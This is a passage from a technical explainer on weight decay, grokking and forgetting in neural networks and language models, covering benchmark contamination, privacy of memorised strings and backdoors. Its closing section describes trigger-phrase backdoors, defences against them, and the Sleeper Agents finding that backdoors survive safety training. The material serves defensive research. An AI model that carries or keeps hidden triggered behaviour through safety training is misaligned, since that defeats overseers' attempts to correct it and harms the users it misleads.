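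Cleanup also involves more than the decay of old updates. With ηλ = 0.001, an update made at epoch 1,400 keeps only about 0.03% of its direct contribution by epoch 9,400, yet the memorising part was still strong enough at that point to spoil the answers to unseen pairs. The gradient must have kept renewing it. It probably faded because the rule had become good enough to fit the training pairs on its own, which left little error for the gradient to correct.

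The cleanup was almost complete. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from the finished network's output, the loss fell by 70%. Something unhelpful had therefore remained, but the loss was already close to zero before the deletion. When they instead removed the directions that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

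Every memorised answer in this experiment was correct, so the network's answers to its training pairs stayed the same during cleanup, while its way of producing them changed.

### Wrong answers that a network learns and then drops

*To grok or not to grok* provides a better test of forgetting, because some of the training answers were wrong and the rule could not reproduce them. The main network has one hidden layer of 500 units, each of which squares the sum it receives. It learned addition modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 pairs, and the researchers replaced the answers to 35% of those pairs (about 1,650) with random numbers. They trained it with AdamW for 2,000 steps at η = 0.01, with squared-error loss and the whole training set at each step.

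| λ | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised |
| 5 | Between 65% and 100% | Near 100% | Partly memorised |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Dropped |
| 20 | Chance, after a late collapse | Chance, after a late collapse | Dropped, then the rule too |

At λ = 15, accuracy on the training pairs is low because the network gives the true answer to the mislabelled ones, which counts as an error. With regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs, and then its training accuracy suddenly fell to about 65%. The network had therefore learned the wrong answers and then lost them, so this was erasure rather than prevention. The wrong answers stayed in the training data throughout, so weight decay was working against a gradient that pushed the network back towards them.

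The researchers could also identify which hidden units did the memorising. A unit that takes part in the rule has weights that rise and fall regularly as the input number goes from 0 to 96, like one of the clocks above. A unit that memorises has irregular weights. To measure the difference, they split each unit's weights into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σxⱼ⁴ / (Σxⱼ²)²

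where xⱼ is the strength of frequency j. If one frequency has all the strength, the ratio is 1. If ten frequencies share it equally, the ratio is 1/10.

Without decay, the units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. The researchers then deleted units one at a time. When they started with the least regular units, accuracy on the mislabelled pairs fell while accuracy on unseen and correctly labelled pairs stayed high. The network kept the wrong answers but lost the rule when they deleted the most regular units first. So the two kinds of learning were in largely separate units. With λ = 15, almost all the irregular units were gone and regular ones had replaced them.

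At λ = 5, the network answered some mislabelled pairs correctly even though it still stored the wrong answers. When the researchers deleted the regular units, it gave more of those wrong answers than before, which shows that the rule had been outweighing them. At λ = 15, this increase was small and appeared only near the end of the deletions.

Even at λ = 15, the network kept a trace of the wrong answers it had memorised. The researchers plotted its scores for four mislabelled pairs and found two peaks at every strength of decay, one at the true answer and one at the wrong answer from the training data. Strong decay made the wrong peak much lower than the true one but didn't flatten it. The network would therefore pass a test that checks only its top answer, though someone who read its other scores might still find the wrong label. The gradient presumably keeps renewing the trace, since the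 mislabelled pairs stayed in the training data. The experiment didn't test whether the trace would vanish if they were removed.

Batch normalisation also let the network ignore the wrong labels. The researchers put a normalisation step after the hidden units and trained the network on small batches. The irregular units, which did the memorising, were still there in about the same numbers, but the network had weakened them by learning a lower gain for them than for the regular units. Someone with access to the weights could in principle raise that gain again.

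At λ = 20, as at λ = 15, the network first reached 100% on unseen pairs and ignored the wrong labels. Its weights then shrank steadily towards zero until it was guessing, so weight decay not much stronger than the amount that removed the wrong labels destroyed everything the network had learned. This collapse appeared only in networks that had learned the rule, and only with squaring units (or similar activations) and an optimiser like Adam. The researchers' heuristic explanation is that the gradient near the rule shrinks faster than the weights do and can no longer counteract the decay.

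Networks without squaring units also dropped wrong labels when weight decay was strong enough. These included one-layer transformers, three-layer ReLU networks and a four-layer network that classified handwritten digits. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, networks dropped the wrong labels only in a narrow range of decay strengths. Above that range, the modular-addition network learned neither the rule nor the labels.

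### Why a rule can need smaller weights than memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give the fullest explanation of why decay favours the rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with a small weight norm. In their account, grokking happens when the rule circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn, so the network memorises first. As the rule circuit develops, training can lower the loss and the norm together by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one.

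A simulation with two ready-made circuits, one for memorising and one for the rule, reproduced this pattern. When the researchers made the rule less efficient than memorising, the network never switched to it. When both circuits were equally quick to learn, the network picked up the rule without delay.

Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of pairs to memorise grows. Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, the rule needs a squared norm of 1,000 and each memorised pair adds 1. Memorising 500 pairs then takes a smaller norm than the rule, while memorising 3,000 takes a larger one. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. Here it is 1,000 pairs, whatever the value of λ, because λ multiplies both squared norms equally. The strength of decay should therefore affect how long the switch takes but not which circuit the network ends up using.

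"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tests the idea on one-layer transformers. Some networks were trained on random labels so that they could only memorise, and others on large sets of correct pairs so that they would use only the rule. The weight norm needed for a given score rose with the number of pairs in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others. Results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than some of those that used the rule.

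One result from Nanda and colleagues fits the efficiency account less well. For numbers modulo 53, where there are far fewer pairs, they used λ = 5, and they argue that a smaller set of memorised answers takes stronger decay to remove. On the efficiency account, weaker decay should eventually remove them too. Both could be right if weaker decay would have taken longer than the 40,000 epochs they allowed.

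In the simplified model, weight decay sometimes removes the less efficient circuit and sometimes only weakens it, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights. The leftover peaks at the wrong answers are consistent with a circuit that was only weakened.

### Losing the rule

If the number of examples determines which circuit a network ends up using, then removing examples should make a network lose the rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect and called it ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until every answer was right, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks replaced the rule with memorised answers, so their accuracy stayed at 100% on the subset but fell to nearly zero on the other pairs.

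The researchers had only removed examples, and the rule still gave the right answer for every remaining pair, so conflicting examples can't explain the loss. They found the same kind of loss in nine other tasks, though it was not always complete.

As predicted, the final accuracy hardly depended on how strong the decay was. The prediction applies only when there is some decay. A network that continues training without any would probably keep the rule much longer, because it already answers the whole subset correctly and has almost no error left to correct.

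Ungrokking is the strongest evidence in this field that weight decay can remove something people want to keep. Decay can penalise a useful general skill more than a short list of memorised answers if the examples that support the skill become rare enough. Fine-tuning a model on narrow data creates this kind of situation, though it normally uses far too little decay for the model to switch quickly from the skill to memorised answers.

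Training examples can still affect a network after they are removed. When Varma and colleagues cut the training data to between 800 and 1,000 pairs, networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. For machine unlearning, this means that continued training with weight decay need not produce the same model as retraining from scratch.

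A network can also lose the rule when its data stay the same. Verma trained 20 small transformers on modular addition for 20,000 epochs at four strengths of weight decay (λ). All five networks with λ = 0.1 kept the rule, but four of the 15 with stronger decay did not. Accuracy on unseen pairs had fallen to 46% by the end of a single, longer run with λ = 1. The samples are small, and the cause of the late collapse is unclear.

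### Does the switch need weight decay?

Grokking does not always need weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen grokking without it, although it is slower and often much harder to produce. They therefore call their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this tendency. Another possible explanation is the slingshot, a sudden disturbance in training that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can cause. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in their two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer networks grokked without them.

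The network in *To grok or not to grok* also learned the rule without decay, despite the wrong labels. Given plenty of data, it answered some mislabelled pairs correctly with no explicit regulariser. Smaller training batches strengthened this effect, so the noise from random batches seems to act as a mild regulariser. But without decay, a network ten times wider answered none of the mislabelled pairs correctly, presumably because it had more capacity to memorise the wrong labels.

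In Nanda and colleagues' network, learning the rule and dropping memorised answers happen together, but this experiment shows that a network can do the first without the second. Without weight decay, the squaring network answered unseen pairs almost perfectly while still holding the wrong labels. Weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation could each make it drop those labels completely, but the transformers and three-layer networks needed weight decay.

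The choice of loss may explain some of the disagreement about whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, and *To grok or not to grok* found that networks trained with cross-entropy need much more regularisation than those trained with squared error.

Two 2026 studies support a role for weight decay but don't establish how large that role is. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network to add numbers modulo 23, using 75% of the possible pairs and a weight decay of λ = 2. At first, each hidden unit developed a mixture of frequencies, and the network memorised its training pairs. It then began to answer unseen pairs correctly as one frequency in each unit kept growing and the rest shrank. From about step 10,000, decay slowly brought accuracy on unseen pairs close to 100%.

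In this network, weak frequencies faded inside units that also helped compute the rule, whereas *To grok or not to grok* found largely separate memorising units. The weight norm kept growing while the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply, so a shrinking norm isn't a reliable sign that cleanup is under way. He and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay based on the shape of these curves. Their proofs about how a single frequency comes to dominate a unit concern early training, which they treat separately from grokking.

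Verma varied decay much more systematically. Across 210 runs, small transformers almost never grokked with λ below about 0.016 and nearly always did by λ = 0.1. The threshold was about three times as high for a plain fully connected network. It also depends on how long training lasts, since a run that hasn't grokked might still do so later. Verma doesn't claim that decay is necessary, and cites a 2026 study by Yıldırım in which a transformer with uniform attention generalised without it.

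How decay produces the effect is also uncertain. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had no normalisation layers, so shrinking its weights changed its output directly. Verma's transformers did have them, so some of the benefit of a higher λ may come from the higher effective learning rate.

### How far do these results carry over to larger models?

Some of these experiments can be criticised for using extreme amounts of decay. The next table compares the experiments with the pretraining settings from earlier, using AdamW's usual arithmetic.

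| Training run | η | λ | Share of each weight removed per step | Steps to halve an old update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.003% | 23,100 |
| Verma's transformers, nearly all grokking | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 6,900 |
| Two-layer network, modulo 23 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.02% | 3,500 |
| One-layer transformer, modulo 113 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 690 |
| Squaring network, wrong labels partly dropped | 0.01 | 5 | 5% | 14 |
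| Squaring network, wrong labels fully dropped | 0.01 | 15 | 15% | 4 |

Grokking can happen with only about three times as much decay per step as in pretraining, but the squaring network needed 5,000 times as much as in pretraining to drop all the wrong labels. That network trained for only 2,000 steps, so weaker decay might have removed more of them with longer training. These experiments therefore better support the claim that ordinary decay helps networks find rules than the claim that it clears out false memories.

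Raising λ in a large model to the value that works in a small one can make the large model collapse. Verma's smallest transformers, with 0.82 million parameters, grokked reliably at λ = 1. At the same λ, a version with 85 million parameters had collapsed by epoch 3,000, with every attention head showing the same pattern.

Language models differ from the one-layer transformer more in repetition than in weight decay. The transformer had seen each training pair 9,400 times before its cleanup began, while language models usually see most of their text about once. Even Kim and colleagues' runs on repeated text made only 16 passes. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new examples at every step, its loss on training and unseen examples fell together, without grokking. It did grok when it had only 700 examples to learn from. A model that rarely sees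 the same text twice memorises less, and it has less to gain from switching to a general rule.

Language is also more complicated than a choice between one rule and one memorised list. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, that differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. Their explanation of the sudden switch requires a gap between inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and efficient ones that are learned slowly. If the circuits span a continuous range instead, any change would probably be gradual and hard to notice.

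Varma and colleagues point to one related finding outside arithmetic. Singh and colleagues studied transformers that learned to use examples given in the prompt. Networks trained without weight decay later came to rely on answers stored in their weights instead, while those trained with it stayed good at using the examples. Varma and colleagues suggest that the circuit for using the examples is more efficient than the one for recalling stored answers, but they did not test this.

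The plumber's telephone number also differs from a mislabelled sum because no rule gives an alternative to the digits 0142, whereas the rule for sums gives a different answer to the same question and is supported by thousands of correct pairs. The closest parallel is a misprint, where one page gives the number as 555-0147 and a hundred others have it right, but training on those other pages could overwrite the misprint even without weight decay.

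## Does weight decay make language models forget what they were trained on?

Language models forget much of what they learn from individual texts as training continues, and stronger weight decay makes them forget faster. But models trained with the usual amount of weight decay forget only slightly more than models trained with none, so training on new text appears to cause most of the forgetting. The best evidence comes from text that a model trained on for a while and then never saw again.

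### Test questions in the training data

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions leak into the training data, a model can score well just by remembering them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how long this advantage lasts.

The researchers trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, word for word, at random places in the training data. Some questions appeared four times and others up to 144 times. Another 10,000 questions were held out, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups measures how much the model gained from seeing the inserted questions. They removed questions with very similar wording because near-duplicates would distort the comparison. As a check, they gave the held-out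 questions to a heavily contaminated model, which scored 42.2%, against 41.9% for a clean one.

Bordt and colleagues measure training text in Chinchilla budgets, named after a language model whose developers worked out how much text suits a model of a given size. One budget is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion tokens for a model with 124 million parameters. Many recent models train on well over one budget. OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 17.5 budgets.

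After one training budget, the 124-million-parameter model correctly answered 42% of held-out questions, 48% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. Larger models tended to gain more from seeing a question a few times, even when they were trained on proportionally more text. Longer training reduced the gain. When 12 copies of each question were scattered through the run, the small model's advantage on those questions was 18 percentage points after two budgets and undetectable after 15.

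To test whether forgetting was responsible, the researchers trained the small model for 15 budgets but inserted the questions only during the second. The gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions peaked at the end of that budget and then narrowed. After one more budget of fresh text, the model still did better on the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After five, the accuracy advantage was gone, even for questions inserted 144 times.

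Bordt and colleagues call this complete forgetting, but they mean only that the model was equally accurate on the two groups of questions. That is the least demanding test of removal. They did not look for traces of the old questions inside the network or check whether the model would relearn them unusually fast.

They then tried something similar on partly trained OLMo models. Inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks into the training data raised OLMo-7B's accuracy by an average of 17 points. Over the next 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 87% of that gain disappeared. On two of the benchmarks the model was no longer significantly better than before the insertion, and on the other two it kept a gain of about 2 points. A version with about 1 billion parameters followed almost the same forgetting curve after the researchers adjusted for size. The larger model had 5.9 times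 as many parameters and needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget the same amount.

### Changing only the decay

None of this shows that weight decay caused the forgetting, so Bordt and colleagues tested it directly. They took the small model just after it had seen the questions and continued training it with four values of λ, keeping everything else the same. The model forgot faster with more decay. They had to plot 62,500 steps to show the process at λ = 0.1, but only 120 at the strongest setting.

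In all four runs, the gap in loss shrank faster than the cumulative decay factor, which is the share of an old update still directly present in the weights. This may be because new text was overwriting the old content, or because the behaviour faded faster than the weights.

OLMo-7B illustrates the second possibility. With the pretraining settings used earlier (η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1), an old update keeps about 47% of its size after 25,000 steps. If a network stores a pattern as a product of two weights and both shrink to 47%, the pattern shrinks to 22%. That is not far from the 13% of the accuracy gain that OLMo-7B retained. Forgetting faster than the decay factor predicts therefore does not by itself show that new text was the cause.

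The experiment also has two weaknesses as a test of direct erasure. First, it compares the model's performance on two groups of questions, and the difference can shrink because the model has become bad at both. This is a concern at very high λ, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that λ = 10 during pretraining could make a model's predictions much worse. Second, stronger decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate and lets new text change the model faster. Bordt and colleagues did not include a run without decay at a matching effective learning rate, so they showed that changing λ changes the speed of forgetting, but not how much of that change comes from the old updates shrinking.

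### Forgetting without decay, and decay without new text

At its default strength, weight decay speeds up forgetting that would mostly happen anyway. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the original experiment with no weight decay, the model still forgot most of what it had gained from the questions, though somewhat more slowly, especially for those it had seen 144 times. After five budgets of fresh text, it still had a small but statistically significant advantage, while the model with λ = 0.1 had none.

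In another run, they kept the usual decay but, after the questions had appeared, trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text. The gap in loss narrowed at first and then levelled off above zero, whereas it had kept narrowing in the run with fresh text and the same decay. This helps explain why some earlier studies found that forgetting stopped before it was complete, since many of them trained on the same data for several epochs.

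This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of weight decay, in which anything the data no longer support shrinks exponentially until it is gone. One possible explanation from the theory is that, in normalised layers, old patterns fade only when new gradients turn the weights in other directions. Another is that the repeated text supported some of the same weights as the questions. The experiment did not test either explanation directly.

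The timing of the repetitions also mattered. In the runs that scattered questions throughout training, the model best retained those whose copies happened to be spread evenly, followed by those concentrated near the end, then those concentrated near the beginning. So a model may remember the plumber's number better if it trains on ten websites listing it at widely separated times than if it trains on all ten in the last few days.

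### Have OLMo-7B and Llama 3 forgotten their early data?

Only a few companies can afford to repeat these experiments on the largest models. But the cumulative decay factor is easy to calculate, because it depends only on λ and the learning rate at each step. Bordt and colleagues calculated it for two large training runs. In OLMo-7B, the direct contribution of updates from the first 40% of training had fallen almost to zero by the end. The same was true of the first 10% in Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming that Meta used λ = 0.1. Bordt and colleagues conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

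To reduce an update to a fraction ε of its original size takes about

ln(1/ε)/(λ × average learning rate)

steps. With λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.00004, for example, an update falls to 1% after about 1.15 million steps. The largest runs do sometimes last more than a million steps, so "almost zero" is plausible, but it need not mean an exact zero.

Bordt and colleagues compared forgetting with the decay factor only in the 124-million-parameter model, and they acknowledge that extending the result to much larger models is a hypothesis. The inference also works in only one direction, because a decay factor well above zero does not show that a model remembers something. In the 124-million-parameter run, even the random starting weights still made a visible contribution after 15 budgets, but the model had lost its advantage on the inserted questions by the seventh.

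Even where the estimate is right, it applies to content that appeared only in the early data. Later text kept reinforcing Llama 3's grammar and its knowledge of well-known facts. The plumber's number might disappear if his page appeared early and no later page repeated the number.

Early data can also affect the final model after its own updates have faded, because every later update started from weights that the early data helped shape. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this. The final model may therefore differ from one trained without the early data, even if nothing remains of the original updates.

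### Which parts of training does a model retain?

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention over whole training runs. They ran each finished model over its own training batches in the original order and recorded the loss on each batch. A lower loss means the model has retained more of that batch. They computed 578 of these loss curves for models with between 111 million and 3.9 billion parameters, using text that each model had seen only once.

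The shape of the curve depended mainly on

τ = 1/(ηλT)

where T is the number of steps in the run. This is the lifetime of an update, 1/(ηλ), as a share of the whole run. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, τ is about a third. Bergsma and colleagues changed the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the batch size separately, and runs with the same τ had nearly the same curve. A model with 3.3 billion parameters also matched one with 111 million. As τ fell, which is what stronger decay causes, the best-retained part of training moved later.

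The arithmetic of AdamW explains much of this. An update's direct share of the final weights is its learning rate multiplied by all the decay that follows. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, and s is the fraction of training completed when the update enters. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, its share is proportional to

(1 − s) · e^(−(1 − s)²/2τ)

For τ below 1, this share is largest at s = 1 − √τ. In the example above, the updates with the largest share come 42% of the way through training with λ = 0.1, and 82% of the way through with λ = 1 and the same learning rate. Earlier updates have decayed more, and later ones were smaller to begin with because the learning rate had dropped.

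The last text a model sees is therefore not always what it remembers best. The developers of Llama 3 tried ending training on problems from a school maths benchmark, which improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark but not the 405-billion-parameter model's. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this final phase lasted only about three steps for the larger model, at a learning rate close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing that it could retain. This explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain the model to test it.

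The direct shares alone predict too much retention of early data, so Bergsma and colleagues added a correction. If c is an update's direct share and t is the fraction of training completed, they predict a loss of

1 − √c · t^m

on a scale where 1 is the highest point of the curve. The exponent m comes from small training runs and depends on τ and the amount of text per parameter. With this correction, the predicted and measured shapes had correlations between about 0.97 and 0.99 at every size from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters.

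They explain the extra forgetting by how the network changes after each update. The change that teaches a model the plumber's number suits the weights at that moment. After 50,000 more steps, the surrounding weights are different, and what remains of the change may no longer produce the number. This would also explain why forgetting in Bordt and colleagues' experiment was faster than the decay factor alone would predict.

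Weight decay influences which data the model forgets, but the model forgets unevenly even without it. When Bergsma and colleagues reduced λ to zero, the curve settled into a fixed shape that reflected the learning-rate schedule, rather than flattening, and it was very close to the curve at λ = 0.001. They also found that the total drop in loss across all batches stayed about the same when τ changed. By that measure, stronger decay makes a model retain recent data better and older data worse, without reducing how much it retains overall.

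To check that the curves reflect real influence, they trained 610-million-parameter models, each with a block of programming text in a different tenth of the run. Under all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the model predicted new programming text best when the block fell where the curve was lowest. The test measured a useful skill rather than recall of particular passages, but it shows that data at the curve's low points affect the final model most.

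### Less overfitting and easier fine-tuning

The finding that total retention stays about the same seems to conflict with *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, which found that the gap in loss between training text and unseen text narrowed as weight decay (λ) increased.

The two studies measure retention from different baselines, which may explain why they disagree. Bergsma and colleagues measured each drop from the highest point of the same curve. If a model with little decay retains a small amount from every batch, even the highest point is lower than it would be for unseen text, and their total leaves out that amount. The other study measured from unseen text and would include it. If this explains the disagreement, stronger decay does reduce overall retention. The disagreement could also come from the models, which the two groups trained on different amounts of text relative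 to their size.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* is mainly about how well a pretrained model learns new tasks, which the researchers call its plasticity. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension and refusing harmful requests. Models pretrained with λ above the default of 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, unless the decay was strong enough to spoil pretraining.

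This held even when stronger decay made the pretrained model slightly worse. One model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 140 tokens per parameter, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

| λ in pretraining | Loss on unseen text before fine-tuning | Reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | Better than λ = 0.1 |

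With only one budget of text, the models did best on the reasoning tasks after pretraining at λ = 1.0. Loss on unseen text was lowest at values between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, so stronger decay than usual could improve both reasoning performance and loss at that length of training.

These models may have learned new tasks more easily because useful information was better organised inside them. The researchers used linear probes to read the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a film review from the models' activations, and the probes were generally more accurate in models with more weight decay. The researchers also mention a familiar trade-off between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge, but they did not test whether the models learned more easily because they had forgotten more.

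The attention matrices stayed near full rank at the default λ = 0.1, although weight decay should reduce their rank according to the low-rank argument. At λ = 1.0, the rank of the combined query and key matrix, which determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, fell by roughly half. The combined value and projection matrix, which determines what information the model passes on, stayed close to full rank. In another family of models, the rank of this second matrix was stable up to λ = 1.0 and collapsed beyond that, along with the model's performance.

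So decay is not emptying the attention matrices of a model like this at λ = 0.1, whatever the model forgets. A model can still forget when its matrices have full rank, because new patterns can replace old ones. But that would be overwriting, which fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that the supply of fresh text matters so much.

### Telephone numbers are not benchmark questions

Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to random strings and other uniquely identifying information. A benchmark question is in ordinary English, and a model that has forgotten it can still answer from general knowledge or by guessing among a few options. A seven-digit telephone number, however, is one of ten million possibilities. A preference for the correct answer that is too slight to visibly affect a multiple-choice score could, if it were for the correct telephone number, greatly reduce the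 number of guesses someone needs to find it.

Some evidence suggests that models also forget sensitive strings. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other trained on the same text with added biographies, book passages and test questions. Models remembered a password that appeared once in a small training set better than the same password in a larger one. Six more models received the added text at different stages of pretraining, and they could forget sensitive data that did not appear again. *Hubble* therefore recommends putting such data early in training. These comparisons changed the data, so they cannot separate the effect of weight decay from that of new text.

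Other results suggest that the order of the training data matters less for exact recall. In a large study, Biderman and colleagues (2023) looked for passages that the Pythia language models could reproduce word for word and found them spread almost at random through the training data. Bergsma and colleagues, who cite this study, suggest that exact reproduction is too coarse a measure to detect gradual changes in retention. But exact reproduction is the main concern for somebody worried about a private number. The curves from Bergsma and colleagues are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show which passages a model can recite.

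A string can also come back after a model seems to have forgotten it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses people could extract from language models during training. Some addresses became impossible to extract, then became extractable again at a later checkpoint, when new training text shared short sequences of tokens with them. At least some of the apparently forgotten content must therefore still have been in the weights. By the same process, pages listing other businesses with 555 numbers might revive the plumber's number without containing it.

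### Behaviour can disappear long before the knowledge behind it

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured this delay directly. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, in which every symbol could expand into any of several pairs of simpler symbols. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the expansion rules. The new data omitted the other rules but did not contradict them.

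The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the deleted rules. But when such a sequence appeared in the input, they still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. A deleted expansion and a permitted expansion of the same symbol still had nearly the same internal representation. That knowledge began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

A transformer trained on English and French text behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before then, but relearned it much less readily if French returned later.

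In the grammar experiments, the slow loss of the representations seems to come from random noise in the training updates, which gradually moves the weights away from their pretrained values. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate η and found that the time until the representations faded was proportional to 1/η², as expected for steps in random directions, whereas the time until the behaviour stopped was proportional to 1/η, as expected for steps mostly in the same direction.

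Weight decay could make the slow loss of representations happen sooner. Whenever 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken, the representations disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Decay had little effect on how fast the behaviour stopped. When the researchers instead pulled the weights towards their pretrained values, the representations faded later or not at all. These results are better evidence of erasure than a fall in accuracy because they concern what the network still represents internally, but they come from small models and an artificial grammar.

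Halving the learning rate η doubles the time that decay takes and quadruples the time that noise takes, so decay should matter relatively more in fine-tuning at low learning rates. Decay is still slow. At the learning rate of 0.0001 that Luo and colleagues mostly used, λ = 0.1 gives a timescale of 100,000 steps, and the timescale is a hundred times as long in the short fine-tune considered earlier.

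## Can weight decay remove backdoors or chosen content after training?

Weight decay alone is unlikely to remove a backdoor or chosen content from a trained model. It shrinks wanted and unwanted weights at the same rate, and ordinary fine-tuning ends long before it shrinks them much. Some methods shrink only selected weights, which can suppress content much faster. But suppressed content often comes back after a little more training, even on data that doesn't include it.

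### Should a behaviour that training never uses fade away?

Suppose a language model gives the plumber's real number unless the prompt contains an unusual phrase, in which case it gives a swindler's number. This behavior is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. If the phrase never appears in later training text, the weights that respond to it don't lower the loss, but they still add to the weight norm. In theory, weight decay should gradually remove the backdoor, like any other content that the later training text doesn't support.

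The behaviour could stop well before the weights have decayed close to zero. Suppose the trigger adds 6 to the score of the swindler's number, while training on later text keeps the real number's score at 4. If the backdoor depends on a single unsupported weight, its contribution falls from 6 to 4 in about 13,500 steps at the pretraining settings used earlier (η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1). After that, the model gives the real number again, although the weight still has about two-thirds of its original value.

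This argument assumes that the weights have no other use. If ordinary data support them even slightly, they can survive, because they cost so little. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0005, a hundred weights of 0.04 add only 0.00004 to the loss. If those weights happen to lower the loss on ordinary data by more than that, removing them would make the total worse. (A small cost doesn't protect weights that have no support at all.)

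The backdoor may also share weights with other tasks, since a language model has to recognise phrases and produce digits for many purposes. In the earlier example of the plumber and the baker, an unsupported link survived because it used weights that the supported links needed. If a normalisation layer follows the weights, shrinking them doesn't weaken the backdoor until new updates change their direction.

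The remaining obstacle is time. In the short fine-tune considered earlier, decay is far too slow to remove a backdoor.

### Backdoors under further training on clean data

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, compared defences for image classifiers that already had a backdoor. An attacker had tampered with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the defender had only clean images equal to 5% of the dataset. The next table gives the share of triggered images on which the backdoor worked, for three of the eight backdoors in the study.

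| Backdoor | Before any defence | After fine-tuning on clean images | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 1.5% | 57.1% |
| B | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| C | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.04% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated backdoors A and C but hardly affected B. Training on clean data can therefore remove a backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know which kind a model has can't rely on this method.

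Pruning tests the argument about unused weights more directly. This defence deletes the units that respond least to clean images until accuracy drops noticeably, then fine-tunes the rest. If a backdoor depended on units that clean images don't use, pruning would remove it more thoroughly than decay could. That may be what happened with backdoor C, but afterwards A still worked on more than half of the triggered images and B on nearly all of them.

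Lin and colleagues also found signs that backdoors share units with the ordinary task. They trained one copy of a network to do worse on clean images and another to do worse on triggered ones. The units whose weights changed most tended to be the same in both copies. During the training to do worse on clean images, the units of a backdoored network also had larger gradients than those of a network without a backdoor. So clean images strongly affected the units involved, which conflicts with the idea that a backdoor is a dormant part of the network that receives no gradient.

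Lin and colleagues based their own defence on these findings. They set the most-changed weights in the most-changed units to zero. They then fine-tuned the network on clean images with a penalty on large gradients, because ordinary fine-tuning tended to bring the backdoor back.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found similar persistence in language models. The backdoors they inserted survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts, and were most persistent in the largest models. The experiment tested standard safety training rather than weight decay.

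Neither experiment separates the effect of weight decay from that of the new gradient updates. A researcher could separate them by running the three-copy comparison described earlier (with decay, without decay, and without decay but at a matching effective learning rate), then briefly retraining each copy on a few triggered examples.

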